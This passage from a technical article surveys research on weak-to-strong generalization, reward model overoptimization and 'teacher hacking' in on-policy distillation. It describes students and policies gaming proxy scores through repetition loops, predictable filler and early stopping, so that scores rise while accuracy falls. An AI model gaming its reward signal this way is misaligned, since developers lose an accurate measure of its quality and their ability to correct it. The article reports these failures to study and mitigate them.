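Later theory explains why stopping early can help. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified student network that learns the parts of a task at different speeds and picks up some of its teacher's errors more slowly, so for a period the student is better than its teacher. The best time to stop depends on the task, and sometimes no single time suits every part of it. If the teacher cannot represent part of the task at all, the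 student cannot recover that part whenever training stops. However, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves for another simplified model that a student trained on a finite sample can outperform its teacher without early stopping.

Another option is to remove the teacher's likely errors from the data, but this can also reduce variety. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but past a certain point the student got worse because too many hard questions had been removed. The average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

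Shi and colleagues therefore had the partly trained student answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training data. With Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B on grade-school mathematics, filtering raised the student's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%, and adding its answers to the harder, discarded questions raised it to 81.5%.

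## The comparison with reward models, and failures on student-written text

The strong students in the weak-to-strong experiments got worse by fitting an imperfect supervisor too closely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same problem. In that method, a developer trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can push the reward model's score before the responses get worse.

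### Reward model overoptimization

Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

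With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of KL(π, π₀), where π₀ is the starting model and π the optimized one. If the gold score is zero at the start, it follows

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets the loss from overoptimization. Both are fitted to the curves, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

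Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores. Training on the same comparisons for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score, because selecting for a high proxy score would then still raise the gold score, only more slowly.

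They did not find a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence from the starting model that the developer allows, the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In their model, the gold scores of possible responses are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can't support a gain much larger than the best of those responses would give. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the smaller limit applies.

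They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold gain. For the smallest proxy, log M without the root did almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 percent. A developer should therefore increase K only in step with log M. The formula is an upper bound and doesn't by itself predict the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

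### Where the comparison holds

The T5 experiment has a counterpart for each part of the reward model experiment:

| Role | Reward model experiment | T5 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the truth | Gold reward model | Oracle |
| Imperfect copy of it | Proxy reward model | Teacher |
| Model in training | Optimized language model | Student |
| Measure of progress | Distance from the starting model, which grows | Distance to the teacher, which shrinks |

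Tiapkin and colleagues point out the difference in the last row. It matters because imitation has an end point, where the student matches the teacher exactly, and a developer can test the teacher before distillation begins. A reward score has no such end point, and the highest-scoring responses may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

In the T5 runs with online data, the student kept getting closer to the oracle as optimization continued. In reinforcement learning, which also trains on newly written responses, the gold score fell. Reusing fixed data can therefore explain teacher hacking in the T5 runs, but not reward model overoptimization.

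### When distillation becomes reinforcement learning

Much of this contrast disappears in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates it. Suppose the loss is reverse KL, and let s(v) and t(v) be the probabilities that student and teacher give to token v in some context. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(s, t) = Σᵥ s(v) · log s(v) − Σᵥ s(v) · log t(v) = −( H(s) + E[log t(v)] )

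E averages over tokens drawn from the student, and H(s) is the student's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. Minimizing reverse KL is therefore the same as maximizing the expected value of log t(v) plus the entropy. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to treat the teacher as a reward model whose reward for a token is log t(v). Without the entropy term, the best student would always choose the teacher's most likely token.

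Many implementations evaluate only the token that the student actually drew, and weight the update by

a = log t(v) − log s(v)

A positive weight makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In the earlier three-token example, the early student's first token would get a weight of log(0.70/0.34) = 0.72, and its third token log(0.02/0.33) = −2.80.

The identity covers one context at a time. The usual update treats the contexts as fixed, so it ignores how a token changes later contexts. A student can receive good scores for every later token in a response that went wrong near the beginning.

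Many developers of current models use on-policy distillation. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, and Cui and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V4. One attraction is that it can take less compute than reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes the Qwen3 developers' AIME 2024 scores of 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation and 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

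The same post calls reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that low KL always corresponds to behaviour that is probably desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". This claim concerns agreement with the teacher and leaves open whether the teacher is right. The post's own example shows the difference. A student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic, when the correct answer was zero because the ice melts. The teacher solves this problem correctly, and its probabilities penalized the phrases that led the student astray, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

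### Repetition on student-written text

Cui and colleagues compared a pair of models for which on-policy distillation works with a pair for which it fails. They tested the models on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026:

| Model | Correct | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: JustRL-1.5B | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Student: R1-Distill-1.5B, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
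| The same student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Teacher: Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student: Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| The same student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

In the failing pair, the student's accuracy rose slightly, but almost every response ran to the limit of about 8,000 tokens. The teacher rarely writes such text. The failure did not show in the training loss, which converged as smoothly as in the successful pair.

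The student can behave this differently from the teacher even when the divergence per token is small. The gap between 99.4% and 2.1% in the table implies a reverse KL of at least 3.8 over a whole response. Spread over the student's average length of about 8,160 tokens, that minimum is less than 0.0005 per token. A student that matched the teacher's distribution over whole responses would reach the limit only 2.1% of the time. The student therefore exploits token-by-token scoring, and its failure doesn't show that full agreement with the teacher is harmful.

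The problem was visible before training. The researchers ranked the starting student's responses by the average weight, a, that the teacher gave their tokens. In the successful pair, the highest-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct. In the failing pair, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. A developer can run the same check before paying for a training run.

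Two changes raised accuracy without replacing the teacher. Ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 3.08 percentage points, from 10.16% to 13.24%, even though it left only about a tenth of the responses for training. The same change raised accuracy by 0.51 and 2.58 points with two larger teachers. Starting from a student that had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions prevented the collapse. Average accuracy was then 16.38%, partly because that student was better to begin with.

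Yu and colleagues explain why a teacher can give high probability to text that it would hardly ever write, a failure they call "student-induced teacher hacking". During distillation, the share of responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and in one response the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The researchers then took phrases from such loops and varied how many times they appeared in the context. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and the teacher continued the student's loops in 93% of cases when it generated text from them. Because the two models agree once a loop has started, the loss does almost nothing to train the student to end it.

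Their correction, called TIDE, trains only where the models disagree most. Some tokens are much more likely under the student than under the teacher, and their weights can become extremely negative. TIDE replaces the weight a with

h(a) = 2 · (e^(a/2) − 1)

which is close to a for small disagreements and never falls below −2. Other tokens are likely under the teacher, but the student almost never writes them, so an update that evaluates only the student's own choices can't reinforce them. TIDE trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at the positions where it gives them too little probability. Each correction applies to the worst fifth of positions.

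With Qwen3-8B as teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as student, ordinary on-policy distillation left average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks at its starting level of 6.9%. TIDE raised it to 20.3% and cut the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. For the better-matched pair of JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, TIDE added only one point of accuracy. Accuracy can also improve without a drop in repetition. With a quarter of the usual weight on the second correction, accuracy was still 20.1%, but responses averaged almost 27,000 tokens.

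Teacher hacking can also occur when token scores are averaged over a response. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that filler can dilute the penalty for a wrong solution. For instance, a wrong solution of 500 tokens with a total score of −50 has an average of −0.1. Adding 4,500 predictable tokens that score about zero raises the average to about −0.01 without changing the solution. Stopping after a safe opening sentence can also give a good average. In both the runs with filler and the runs with early stopping, the average score rose while accuracy fell. This is the closest parallel in distillation to the curves that Gao and colleagues found for reward models. Limiting extreme token scores stabilized training.

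### Students that pass their teacher and fall back

A different failure occurs without loops. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that take a series of actions) on simulated household tasks. A small Gemma student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, above its teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued. Success rates rose and then fell in nine of 11 runs, which used several distillation methods.

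To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a task requires two decisions and the teacher makes each correctly 83% of the time, so it completes the task 69% of the time. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. If training improves the weak decision quickly and worsens the strong one slowly, the student will for a while be near 99% on the strong decision and 83% on the weak one, or 82% overall. Further imitation then lowers the strong decision to 83% as well. The researchers prove that the imitation loss falls throughout in this simplified model. This is the more worrying case under Definition 1, in which the student starts out worse than its teacher.

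In successful attempts, their remedy stops training the student toward the teacher on actions to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does. It also keeps the probabilities of those actions from falling too low. This raised the final success rate by up to 15.2 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The remedy requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded, which many tasks lack.

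### Why the T5 students were safe

All these students trained on text they had just written, which caused no visible harm in the T5 experiment. The direction of the KL divergence can't be the whole explanation, because Tiapkin and colleagues also tested reverse KL, and the household agents' performance declined under forward KL. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, report that the two directions perform about equally well in practice. They also prove that forward KL can lower a student's expected reward even when the teacher is stronger, because a teacher's choice may lead to steps that the student can't complete.

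Length probably matters more. The T5 responses had at most 256 tokens and the summaries at most 128, so an eight-token phrase repeated sixteen times would fill a summary. The failing Qwen students could write 8,000 tokens or more, so a loop could make up most of a response. A high token limit isn't enough to cause failure, though, because the successful pair in the experiment by Cui and colleagues trained with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

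The T5 students also learned from the teacher's whole distribution at each step, while the standard method in the later experiments used only the sampled token, which makes the updates noisier. Yu and colleagues found that the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the gradient, the signal that changes the model's weights. This noise may push a student into loops, but using the full distribution wouldn't necessarily get it out, because the teacher's and student's distributions are nearly the same inside a loop.

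The best-supported explanation is the student's starting point, because the collapse disappeared when Cui and colleagues changed it and kept the teacher and length limit the same. The T5 students had already trained on oracle responses before distillation, much like the fine-tuned student that avoided the collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no such training in the failing runs. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that on-policy distillation works only when student and teacher have compatible thinking patterns. Cui and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both report their main collapses in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so it's unclear how common the problem is among other students.

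The later researchers also had no oracle. They mostly measured accuracy, length and token-level agreement. Repeating the T5 experiment with long responses, and with students that skip the first stage of fine-tuning, would show whether the golden metric can rise on student-written text too.
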